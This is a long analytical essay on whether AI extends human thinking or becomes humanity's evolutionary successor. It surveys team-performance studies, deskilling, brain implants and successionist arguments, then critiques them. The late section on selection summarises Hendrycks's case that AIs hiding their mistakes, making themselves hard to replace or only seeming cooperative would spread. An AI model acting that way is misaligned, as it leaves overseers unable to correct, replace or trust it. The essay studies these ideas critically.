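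The amount people can contribute also depends on how fast they work. Suppose a project takes someone 100 hours, and that 5 of those hours have to stay with a person because they involve judgment or permission that nobody will hand over. AI does the other 95 hours of work 100 times faster, in a little under an hour. The project now takes 5.95 hours. The general formula, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl's work on parallel computing inspired in the 1960s, is

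speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

where *h* is the share of the original time that must pass through a person and *s* is how many times faster the rest becomes. Here that gives

1 / (0.05 + 0.95 / 100) = 1 / 0.0595 ≈ 17

Even if the AI took no time, the person would still need 5 hours, so the project could never run more than 20 times faster. Supervising several projects at once doesn't help, because each still needs 5 hours of the person's attention.

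In 1957 Licklider kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. If a machine had done all of that instantly, he would have worked at most about 7 times faster (1 / 0.15). He admitted that one person's record is a small sample, but it shows how much even a modest human share of the work limits the speedup.

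The limit partly protects people's role, because the slowest part of the process is still necessary. But as AI gets faster, others have more reason to make that part unnecessary. If AI does the other 95 hours of work twice as fast, handing over the last 5 as well would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.9 times to 2, which is hardly worth the risk. If AI is 100 times faster, handing them over would raise it from 17 times to 100. If the machine could do the human part well enough, a company that kept people involved would then be about six times slower than a rival that didn't.

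People can't easily speed up their own part. In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", which appeared in the journal *Neuron*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human thought and action run at about 10 bits a second. A very good typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute. English words have about five letters, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information:

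120 × 5 × 1 / 60 = 10 bits a second

Zheng and Meister found that people process information at similarly low rates in activities as different as memorising cards and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, even though the eyes take in roughly a billion bits a second. In their view, the brain seems to deal with one thing at a time.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that the figure of 10 bits per second leaves out most of what the brain does, such as the constant adjustments that keep someone upright. Their criticism is fair for the brain as a whole, but it matters less for people who direct AI, because they do so mostly by reading, deciding and giving instructions, which are among the slow activities that Zheng and Meister measured. The number of bits in a message also doesn't measure its importance, since a judge can settle a case with one word.

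### People and AI in teams

Experiments give a more direct test of what people add. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did the same task. To compare results on different scales, the researchers divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary, and called the result *g*.

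People with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size (*g*) of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average of −0.23. If only the measured results mattered, using the stronger of the two alone would usually have been better.

The average conceals a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one set of experiments, two of which gave these results:

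| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

A rough calculation shows how much a team's score depends on knowing whether to believe the person or the AI. Suppose that people and the AI make their mistakes independently. On the bird task, both would be wrong on 0.19 × 0.27, or about 5%, of the pictures, so someone who always knew which to believe would score 95%, close to the team's 90%. On the hotel reviews, the same calculation gives 88%. But a coin toss would be right on about 50% of those reviews, and someone who always knew whether to believe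 the coin or the AI would score 86%. Nearly all of the apparent room for improvement there therefore consists of lucky guesses that nobody could pick out. People had hardly anything to add on the reviews, and their contributions lowered the score.

This counts against the idea of AI as an extension, since every improvement in AI moves more tasks from the first row of the table towards the second. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments came before frontier language models and mostly tested systems that sort things into categories. A chatbot can explain itself and answer questions, which might make its mistakes easier to catch.

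In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) use AI agents to carry out and update a review of studies on generative AI. By October 2026 the review covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. As in that review, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), so the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

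There are several reasons for caution. The comparison is slightly unfair to teams because it sets them against the better of two noisy scores, which tends to be inflated by luck. Results varied enormously between studies. The agents may have missed or misread papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage. Because peer review takes time, many of the systems studied are weaker than the best ones now available. If stronger systems have less to gain from human help, the results probably overstate how much people add.

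Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the division of labour was the cause. That explanation is plausible, though, because a person who only reviews the AI's complete answer has to recognise when it is wrong, while a person with a separate part only has to do that part well.

People can still improve the result even when they make the final decision. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which a standard algorithm recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a person made the final choice. These teams scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 scored by the better of the methods that left out either the person or the model. The experiment used only three sequences of customer demand, so the result might not hold for others, but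 it shows that the average loss isn't inevitable.

Chess indicates how long such an advantage might last. The freestyle tournaments of the 2000s allowed teams of people and computers, much as Vinge had proposed. The teams with the best method of working together won, rather than those with the best players or computers, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review. Programs have improved greatly since then. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days before each move, almost every game now ends in a draw, so it is hard to see what the human player adds.

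### Losing the skill to contribute

People's contribution could also shrink if their own skills decline. None of the team studies would show this, since they measure performance on a task at the time. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't cover learning or whether people keep their skills.

In a trial published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how AI affected learning among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. After a lesson, the students practised mathematics problems and then took a test without help. One group practised with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, another with a version that teachers had set up to give hints instead of answers, and a third with only their notes and textbooks. During practice, students using the ordinary version did 48% better than those without AI, and students using the hint-giving version did 127% better. On the test, the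 students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those without AI, so the extra help had no measurable effect on their learning.

The students were at one school, the test came straight after the practice, and GPT-4 often got the problems wrong. Better AI tutors may help more. In a Harvard physics course, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class with an instructor. AI's effect on learning evidently depends on whether it gets the student to do the thinking.

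Adults with years of practice may lose skills too. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

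This wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have changed. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have been more tired. The patients examined without AI in the second period may also have differed from the earlier ones. Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill, and showing that AI was the cause would take a longer study with random assignment.

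The usual reply, which Clark makes, is that people have always given up some skills in exchange for better ones. Few of us can recite an epic poem, but writing was still worth having. This reply is reasonable when the tool is reliable and the lost skill has no other use. But in the earlier calculation, the 5 hours of work left to a person consist of judgment, which people often acquire by doing the other 95. A doctor who no longer learns to find growths unaided will be less able to tell when the system has missed one. Doctors could avoid this by training without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand, but that would take up some of the time AI was supposed to save.

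### Implants and merger

If the link between person and machine is too slow, the obvious remedy is a faster one. Erler and Müller write that Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, reasons that AI will make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. Erler and Müller add that it is much less clear how this would happen.

Brain-computer interfaces record brain activity through implanted electrodes or sensors on the scalp, and software interprets the signals. Implants give clearer readings but carry risks such as infection and bleeding. Some experimental devices can also stimulate the brain. So far, researchers and companies have used implants mainly to help people who are paralysed or cannot speak. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues enabled a woman with motor neurone disease to produce 62 words a minute by attempting to speak, compared with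 about 160 in ordinary conversation. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits a second, and in January 2026 it said 21 people were taking part in its trials.

These are remarkable achievements for the patients, but they only bring people closer to the normal rate of human output. Zheng and Meister expect no implant of this kind to exceed that rate, because thinking is slower than the connection. They joke that Musk could use a telephone instead, since telephones already carry words as fast as people can think of them.

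If the person in the earlier example spent one of their 5 hours reading and typing, an implant that made both instantaneous would leave 4 hours of thought and 0.95 hours of machine work. The project would then run 20 times faster instead of 17. To speed it up much more, an implant would have to take over some of the thinking or change how the brain does it.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects AI to become an extension of human thinking. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny robots will connect the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that by 2045 people will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold. No existing device comes close to this. He regards the expanded intelligence as a continuation of human thinking because the computer-based layers would work with the biological ones as the parts of a brain work together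 now.

Nothing known about the brain proves that merging it with AI is impossible, and brains do adapt to new inputs, as when deaf children learn to hear through cochlear implants. But if the combined mind were a million times as intelligent as a human brain, as Kurzweil predicts, the brain would supply only about a millionth of that intelligence, assuming intelligence can be added up this way at all. A rival system without the brain would be almost as capable. The human would add little to the merged mind, as human players now add little to chess engines, unless the brain contributed something that measures of ability don't capture.

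*Instrumental succession* avoids the engineering problem by claiming that the merger has already begun. It argues that language models are abstractions of human thought in another material, so developing them joins biological and digital thinking. But learning from people isn't the same as merging with them. A biographer who has read every letter Darwin wrote may think a little like him, but Darwin takes no part in the biographer's thinking. Likewise, the models' human origins give them something in common with us, but they don't give any living person a share in what the models do.

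### Choosing the goals

One reply is that people may not need to do much of the work for AI to extend their thinking. A ship's captain chooses where the ship goes but supplies almost none of the power that moves it. On this view, AI extends human thinking because it serves purposes people have chosen, and people could go on choosing them however capable it became.

Knowing which plan to pick is a bigger obstacle here than the slowness of human thought. Picking one plan out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024, and at Zheng and Meister's rate of about 10 bits per second, a person could convey that choice in a second. But someone who reads all thousand plans may need months, and someone who reads the AI's summary relies on the AI to select what matters. Reading every plan wouldn't help if the plans rest on ideas the person can't follow. Even Alpöge, who chose the approach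 to the Riemann hypothesis, wasn't sure that his own summary of the proof made sense.

People also work out what they want partly by doing things. A researcher often starts with one question and finds a better one halfway through, and Licklider wanted computers to help people work out what the question is. If AI does everything between the first instruction and the final result, only the AI can notice the better question. It could report back and ask, but each report takes human time, so the calculation about the 5 hours applies again.

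The reply seems right that a small contribution can be the one that matters, but only if the people who choose an AI's goals can tell whether it is pursuing them. A captain is in charge because she can read the chart and would notice if the ship turned the wrong way. Without a similar check, choosing goals would be more like hoping for an outcome than directing the AI towards it.

### Whether an extended person would still think in human ways

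If people did keep contributing, with the help of better tools or altered brains, they might stay in charge and still come to think quite differently from people today. Earlier tools have already changed how people think. In the early 1930s, the psychologist Alexander Luria told farmers in Central Asia that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many who had never been to school declined to answer, saying they had not been there and spoke only of what they had seen. Those with a little schooling usually said the bears were white.

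The unschooled farmers reasoned well about things they knew, so the difference was probably in how they understood the question. Later work by Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole in Liberia suggested that schooling mattered more than literacy. Still, many people need teaching to acquire the habit of drawing conclusions from premises they have no reason to believe. If "thinking as humans do" means using only the habits people have without any aids, most people who went to school stopped thinking that way as children.

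A more useful standard might be whether other people could learn the new way of thinking. Luria's farmers could have gone to school, and any of Engelbart's contemporaries could have learned to use his writing machine. An implant would fail this standard if it let its owner use concepts that no unaided person could form. *Instrumental succession* suggests that hybrids of humans and AI could have virtually any combination of traits, including ones outside the natural human range. Such a hybrid might remember being an ordinary person but be unable to explain its ideas to ordinary people.

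The change could happen gradually, and other people might notice it before the person does. Clark and Chalmers imagine plugging an extra module into the brain and argue that whatever it did would be as much a part of the person's thinking as if it had always been there. The person might also experience it as their own thinking. But people can be wrong about how they reached a decision, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were. Someone whose implant supplied a conclusion could just as sincerely say they had thought of it themselves.

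## AI as humanity's evolutionary successor

Some writers say that AI would continue the human line, much as children carry on a family after their parents have died, even if machines eventually did nearly all the important thinking and people contributed almost nothing. Whether this is true depends on what counts as evolution and on what would pass from us to the machines.

### Mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its usual name in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He argued that people depend on culture as well as genes, and that we keep a vast and growing amount of culture in brains, libraries and computers. People still have to maintain this culture, but machines do more of the work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could pass directly from one generation of machines to the next and would no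 longer depend on human DNA.

Moravec called this a "genetic takeover", a phrase from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that the first things to evolve on Earth were clay crystals. In his theory, molecules like DNA were at first useful to the crystals and eventually replaced them. Few scientists accept this account of life's origin, but Moravec used it as an analogy for culture, which began by helping human genes survive and might one day carry on without them.

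In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) imagined people living in comfortable retirement, supported by taxes on fully automated companies. Anyone who wanted to become much more than human would have to leave Earth for space, where former humans and machines would redesign themselves without limit. He thought one could describe the outcome as either humanity's "worthy successor" or humanity transformed.

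He expected robots to acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals did, starting with reptile-like perception and movement and reaching human-level reasoning in the 2030s. Instead, language models learned to write essays before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen. This arguably supports his main claim, since a network trained on the contents of libraries takes in human culture more directly than a robot that learns to see and grasp.

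Minsky's *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) answers yes, "but they will be our children". Minsky expected people to replace worn-out parts of their bodies and eventually their brains until they had become machines, so he saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them". He also used "mind-children" for beings that people would design to think a million times faster than we do. Someone whose brain is replaced piece by piece might reasonably claim to be the same person, but a machine built separately was never that person, so Minsky's point about gradual replacement doesn't apply to it.

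### Literal descendants

The economist Robin Hanson goes further, arguing in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines your genes as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. For at least ten thousand years, he argues, most of that code has been in culture, not DNA. Developers are giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and a regard for law, and these AIs will tend to pass them on to the AIs they help build. Natural selection generally favours instincts to support one's descendants, even very different ones. Hanson concludes that people who fight AI because it seems strange are making an evolutionary mistake.

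A reader of Hanson's post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objects that very few evolutionary biologists would use the word this way, because in biology "gene" almost always refers to DNA. This is more than a quarrel about words, since our instincts towards our children evolved while children carried our DNA. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection tends to favour helping a relative when

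*r* × *B* > *C*

Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, *B* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. *r* is 0.5 for a parent and child and 0.25 for a grandparent and grandchild. For an AI it is zero, so no gain to the AI could outweigh a loss to the helper. By this rule, people who put their biological children ahead of AI are not making a mistake.

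Hanson could reply that culture has its own kind of relatedness. Celibate priests leave no children, but their teaching can spread for centuries, though only if later generations accept it. Whether an AI is our cultural descendant therefore depends on which of our ideas and values it actually adopts, and we can't settle that by definition.

Hanson also compares AIs to people who settle in space. He thinks it would be a mistake to forbid anyone to leave Earth because the settlers might one day dominate those who stayed, since no settlers exist yet and they would be our descendants as much as anyone else. He allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space. For AI, the exception would cover anyone who expects their children or grandchildren to compete with AI and lose.

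### Sutton's argument for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, told Patel in 2025 that succession is inevitable. He gave four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
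4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI. In the second case, people could extend their own thinking and stay in charge, so his argument doesn't establish that machines will replace us.

Its first step matters because a united humanity could decide not to build a successor. Countries have sometimes acted together without a world government, as when they phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, though industry had substitutes for those. The last step is plausible when the difference in intelligence is large, as it is between humans and chimpanzees, whose survival now depends mostly on what people decide. The step is less reliable when the difference is small, since most countries aren't run by their most intelligent people.

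Sutton also sees succession as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. *The Evolutionary Framework for Human-Machine Alignment* (2024), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, similarly puts machines at the end of a series that runs from genes through individual learning to culture. Such lists are easy to draw up in hindsight, and since most living things are still microbes, the lists reflect what their authors consider important more than where evolution is heading.

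In Sutton's account, the new stage replaces replication with design. Parents can produce an intelligent child without understanding intelligence, whereas engineers understand what they design and can change it as they wish. By Sutton's own test, today's language models are closer to replicated children than to designed machines. A company can easily copy a model, but its researchers can explain only some of what happens inside, and Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed".

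Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or to see them as something else and be horrified. But if we can choose the label, it can't give us a reason to welcome them, so we would need to have one already.

### What evolution requires

"Evolution" often means no more than gradual change, as in the evolution of the bicycle. Natural selection is a more specific process. In a 1970 paper, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions:

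- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Differential reproduction: some kinds leave more offspring than others.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that make the difference.

Lewontin didn't specify any mechanism of inheritance, so machines could in principle meet these conditions without DNA.

Successive AI models vary, as do rival companies' models, and a single company may train many versions before it releases one. Developers choose many of these differences, but Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to be random. A million running copies of one model, however, provide no more variation than a single copy.

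Heredity is patchier. A company may make a new model by training an old one further, which preserves much of what the old one learned. A model may also learn from text that another model wrote. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues made a "teacher" model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect depended on the two models starting out the same or nearly the same. This is strong evidence that one model can pass a trait to another, even through text unrelated to that trait.

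When a company trains a model from scratch, it doesn't carry over the old model's internal numbers. The new model may still resemble the old one because the same engineers used similar data and methods, just as two cars from the same factory are alike without one being descended from the other.

Differential reproduction is the hardest condition to apply, because it isn't obvious what counts as a model's offspring. Popular models have enormous numbers of running copies, but those copies don't usually produce new models. Companies build later models with methods that worked before, and they keep the versions that bring users back, as Karpathy points out. Selection therefore seems to act more on training methods than on the models themselves.

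*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes current language models as persisting "without descent". Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, notes that developers retrain and update these systems, so improvements accumulate, but the systems don't reproduce independently. He compares the process to Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives. Minsky had expected something similar, an "unnatural selection" that can use explicit plans as well as acquired traits.

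AI models therefore meet Lewontin's conditions only in part. They would meet the conditions fully if they copied themselves with variations and some variants spread faster than others. But Sutton thinks future AIs may not replicate at all, because they will design one another. If he means that design will replace selection altogether, succession would end Darwinian evolution.

Moravec agreed that machines would mostly rebuild themselves instead of reproducing, but thought that Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter". No mind can foresee every consequence of its own redesign, so some would make fatal mistakes and others would happen to choose well. He imagined each machine keeping a set of basic principles that it rarely changed. These would spread or die out with the machines that held them, much as genes do. This argument is convincing as long as there are many machines and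 any of them can fail, but it would not apply to a single system that controlled everything, because selection requires competitors.

### Evolution by joining together

Evolution has also produced new kinds of living thing by combining old ones. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that symbiosis, in which separate things come to depend on one another, is the main source of growing complexity. He illustrates this with an experiment that begins with thousands of short programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. The computer repeatedly picks two, joins them end to end, runs the combined program, and splits it in two again. Programs can rewrite themselves and each other while they run. Little happens at first, but after millions of pairings, programs that copy themselves can appear and take over, even without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas thinks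 fragments that can copy a little code combine into larger programs that copy more.

He sees people and technology in the same way. People depend on machines for food and power, machines depend on people to build them, and he considers AI the newest part of this shared system rather than a rival to it. But the experiment doesn't show that both partners benefit from joining, because a successful program copies itself by overwriting the one it meets. People's place in the system also depends on machines continuing to need them, and Moravec expected that need to end.

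Biologists have a stricter test for when partners become a single individual. In a major evolutionary transition in individuality, things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit, and their reproductive success depends on that of the whole. Single cells formed animals, for example, and some insects formed colonies in which most members don't breed. The partners can also be unrelated. The complex cells that make up our bodies began when two kinds of microbe, an archaeon and a bacterium, joined.

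Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether people and AI could go through such a transition as they become more dependent on each other. Their main model is the origin of the complex cell, according to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of the paper, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, adds that the outcome depends on governance, particularly on whether societies guide the use of AI towards cooperation.

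For dependence to create a new individual, combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that a simple rule could make this possible. Children, who already inherit their parents' genes, would also receive a copy of the algorithms in their parents' AI. Each combination of human and AI would then have its own line of descent.

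To see why the rule matters, suppose that couples who use system A raise three children on average and couples who use system B raise two. For simplicity, suppose too that people marry only users of the same system. If every child receives the parents' system, then after ten generations the number of A users relative to B users has grown by a factor of

(3/2)^10 ≈ 58

If all the children instead buy the newest system, A's advantage disappears with each generation, no matter how much the families depend on AI.

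People today mostly use the newest systems. A human generation lasts about 25 years and companies replace their models far more often, so an inherited model would soon be out of date. Companies also send the same update to millions of households, which removes differences that selection could act on. Rainey points out that children could inherit settings and accumulated data, as some already inherit their parents' devices and subscriptions. Even then, selection would probably take centuries to have much effect.

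This process could work faster on businesses. Firms vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that if a portable AI system held a firm's routines and knowledge, someone could copy it into a new setting and recruit new people to work with it. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition would favour the firms that produced the most successful copies. These firms would tend to select and keep workers who complied with the AI's decisions. This route seems more likely than inheritance within families, because nobody would have to change how they raise children and a firm could open several branches in a year.

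Humans and AI could form a single evolutionary individual, reproducing or failing to reproduce together, and still have separate minds. A lichen is a close partnership between a fungus and algae or bacteria, but nobody thinks it has a mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more a combination of humans and AI would need to be an individual in the cognitive sense.

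The humans in such a partnership might not be in charge either. When complex cells evolved, the archaeon's line produced the nucleus, which controls the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes, with 37 left in humans. Rainey warns that once selection acts on the whole, it makes no difference which part came first. People made AI, but they could still end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

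### Whose evolution it would be

Even if AI evolved by Lewontin's standard, that alone wouldn't make its evolution part of human evolution. "Inheriting" can mean many different things, as more familiar kinds of descent and dependence show.

| | Genes | Culture | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Half from each parent | Learns it from parents and others | Learns some and develops others through human nature |
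| Adopted child | Human, but not from the adoptive parents | Learns it from parents and others | Learns some and develops others through human nature |
| Uploaded person | None in use | Keeps it in memory | Keeps them if the copy is accurate |
| Domesticated animal | Its own kind's, which breeders have shaped | Almost none | None, though breeders favour tameness |
| Mitochondrion | A few from its bacterial ancestors | None | None |
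| Model trained on human text | None | Absorbs a vast amount | Uncertain |

Adoption is the best comparison available to successionists, the people who welcome AI as humanity's heir. Adoptive parents pass on no genes, yet few people would say that their children are any less their heirs, so AI doesn't need our DNA to be our heir. But an adopted child still has human genes and, normally, the capacities to feel pain, enjoy company and love other people. The comparison doesn't show that AI has these capacities.

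An uploaded person would be software that copied someone's brain accurately enough to think as they did. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told guests they would be the last generation that needed to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their consciousness instead. Nobody can do this yet, and philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the same person. If it worked, an upload would inherit more from someone than their child does, but this wouldn't make other AIs, which aren't copied from a person, humanity's heirs.

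Domesticated animals show that a species can flourish by evolutionary standards while its members do badly. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time because people breed them, but few people would want to live like a chicken on a factory farm. Human genes could likewise multiply for thousands of years after humans stopped making important decisions.

A language model inherits far more culture than any child could learn, but human culture contains conflicting values. A model that has read both slave owners and abolitionists can write like either. Its behaviour depends on what developers reward as well as on what people have written. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) says that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares doubt more generally that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you much about what it will want in other circumstances. For example,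 natural selection gave people a desire for sex because it led to children, but people then invented contraception.

An AI might also inherit nothing from us except its existence. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that Elon Musk compared humanity to a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence in 2014 and again in 2025. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then stops running. AlphaZero fits this comparison better than a language model does, because it learned chess without human games, though people still gave it the rules.

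Direct biological descent isn't enough to make something a successor we would welcome either. One of Rainey's examples is a tumour that passes between dogs. It began in the cells of one dog thousands of years ago and has evolved as a separate line ever since. The tumour descends from that dog more literally than any AI will descend from us, but nobody would say that it carries on what was good about the dog's life. Similarly, Patel told Sutton that although the Nazis were human, we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

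### What selection might discard

If AI does evolve, the traits that spread might not be ones people want. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems are likely to meet Lewontin's conditions and that selection will tend to make them selfish, by which he means that they spread at others' expense, whatever they feel or intend. An AI that hides its mistakes or makes itself hard to replace may last longer than one that doesn't. He expects companies and armies to keep giving AI more freedom, because those that hold back risk losing to competitors.

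A small advantage can be enough. If one variety spreads faster than another by a fraction *s* in each round of copying, then

new ratio = old ratio × (1 + *s*)

If one system in 1,000 is selfish and selfish systems have a 10% advantage per round, they will be in the majority after 73 rounds. That would take about 1,800 years at one round per human generation, but less than a year and a half at one round per week.

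The calculation assumes that selfish AIs get copied more, which depends on who controls the copying. People bred wolves into dogs by keeping the tamer ones, and they could also choose which AIs to copy. Hendrycks answers that the people choosing are competing with each other and can't see everything a system does, so they may reward one that only seems cooperative. His argument would be stronger still if AIs came to control their own copying.

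In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom argues that evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent systems while eliminating everything we value. In one of his two scenarios, people have become software and can hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised programs. The most efficient arrangement might eventually contain no conscious mind. In the other, activities such as art, humour and play disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. These activities may have evolved partly to show off abilities, and future minds might have easier ways to prove theirs.

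Suppose that one group of minds reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10% a year, while another spends some of its earnings on music and grows by 9%. If they start out equal, then after 1,000 years the hard-working group would be larger by a factor of

(1.10 / 1.09)^1000 ≈ 9,000

By that time, the musical group would have grown by a factor of more than 10^37, so it could be outnumbered without dying out. But both groups would run short of space and energy long before then, and the musical group's survival would depend on whether anyone protected its share. Bostrom suggests global coordination strong enough to control evolution, which Sutton, in his first step, says humanity lacks.

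In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020), Susan Schneider gives another reason to think consciousness might not last. People seem to need conscious attention mostly for new tasks, and an experienced driver on a familiar road can do without much of it. A superintelligence that had mastered everything might find unconscious processing more efficient. Engineers might also avoid building conscious machines because of the ethical problems they would raise. Schneider doesn't claim to know that this will happen, and her efficiency argument has a gap, because a superintelligence would still face unsolved problems and unpredictable rivals and so might still need whatever consciousness does for us.

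### The successionists' replies

Sutton replied to Patel that most people already have little influence over the future, and that humanity's record is poor. He argued that someone who thinks the world is in a bad state has less reason to fear change, and he warned against feeling entitled to control the future because we were here first. Patel answered that Russians who were unhappy with the tsar still had good reason to ask what sort of revolution was coming. He suggested raising AI as parents raise children, teaching it values such as honesty without planning its whole life. When Sutton asked whether there are values everyone can agree on, Patel said he didn't think so, but that parents can still give their children a good education. Sutton added that change should be voluntary, not imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, since many people would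 presumably refuse it if they could.

Moravec thought that selection could reward decency. Machines that live indefinitely and remember billions of others would trade more easily if they had a reputation for honesty. This is a serious answer to Hendrycks, because cooperation has often helped living things spread. But a good reputation mainly protects those who have something to offer. In the same essay, Moravec predicted that machines in space will probably eat rivals that fail to keep up, and that humans who leave Earth late may usually meet the same fate.

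Hanson replies that human values would change anyway. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* presents an exchange in which Hanson says that attitudes to family, work and religion have changed greatly because successful cultures spread. His opponent, Katja, suggests that core values such as the wish to be happy have changed much less, and that biology limits human values while AI could have any values at all. Hanson says that people are highly malleable and that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do.

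Hanson is right that we should compare future AIs with future humans, who may disagree with us about a great deal, and not with ourselves. But how much each differs from us also matters. We can still follow the grief in the *Iliad* after more than 2,500 years of cultural change, probably because its first listeners had bodies and families like ours. An AI might write about grief equally well without having felt it.

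Other successionists think only some successors would be acceptable. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive* and other interviews, the podcaster Daniel Faggella asks what would make a successor "worthy", meaning so capable and so morally valuable that we would prefer it to control the future. This avoids most of the objections about descent, because a worthy successor wouldn't have to be related to us. It also means that calling AIs our children wouldn't be enough to justify handing over power. Anyone defending the handover would have to show that a particular AI was conscious, or valuable for some other reason, and that its successors would stay that way.

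## What each view implies for catastrophic risk

Whether an AI thinks like a human does not determine whether it is dangerous. Human dictators have caused catastrophes, and octopuses pose no threat to humanity although their minds are very different from ours. The way an AI thinks still affects the risk, because it affects what people can predict about the system and which of its faults their tests would find.

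### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

People who argue about AI risk in public seldom base their arguments on the idea that AI minds would be alien. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, entrepreneurs and others. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

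| Kind of claim | Share of all claims in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is or was true | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether good AI systems could contain a rogue one before it did irreversible harm.

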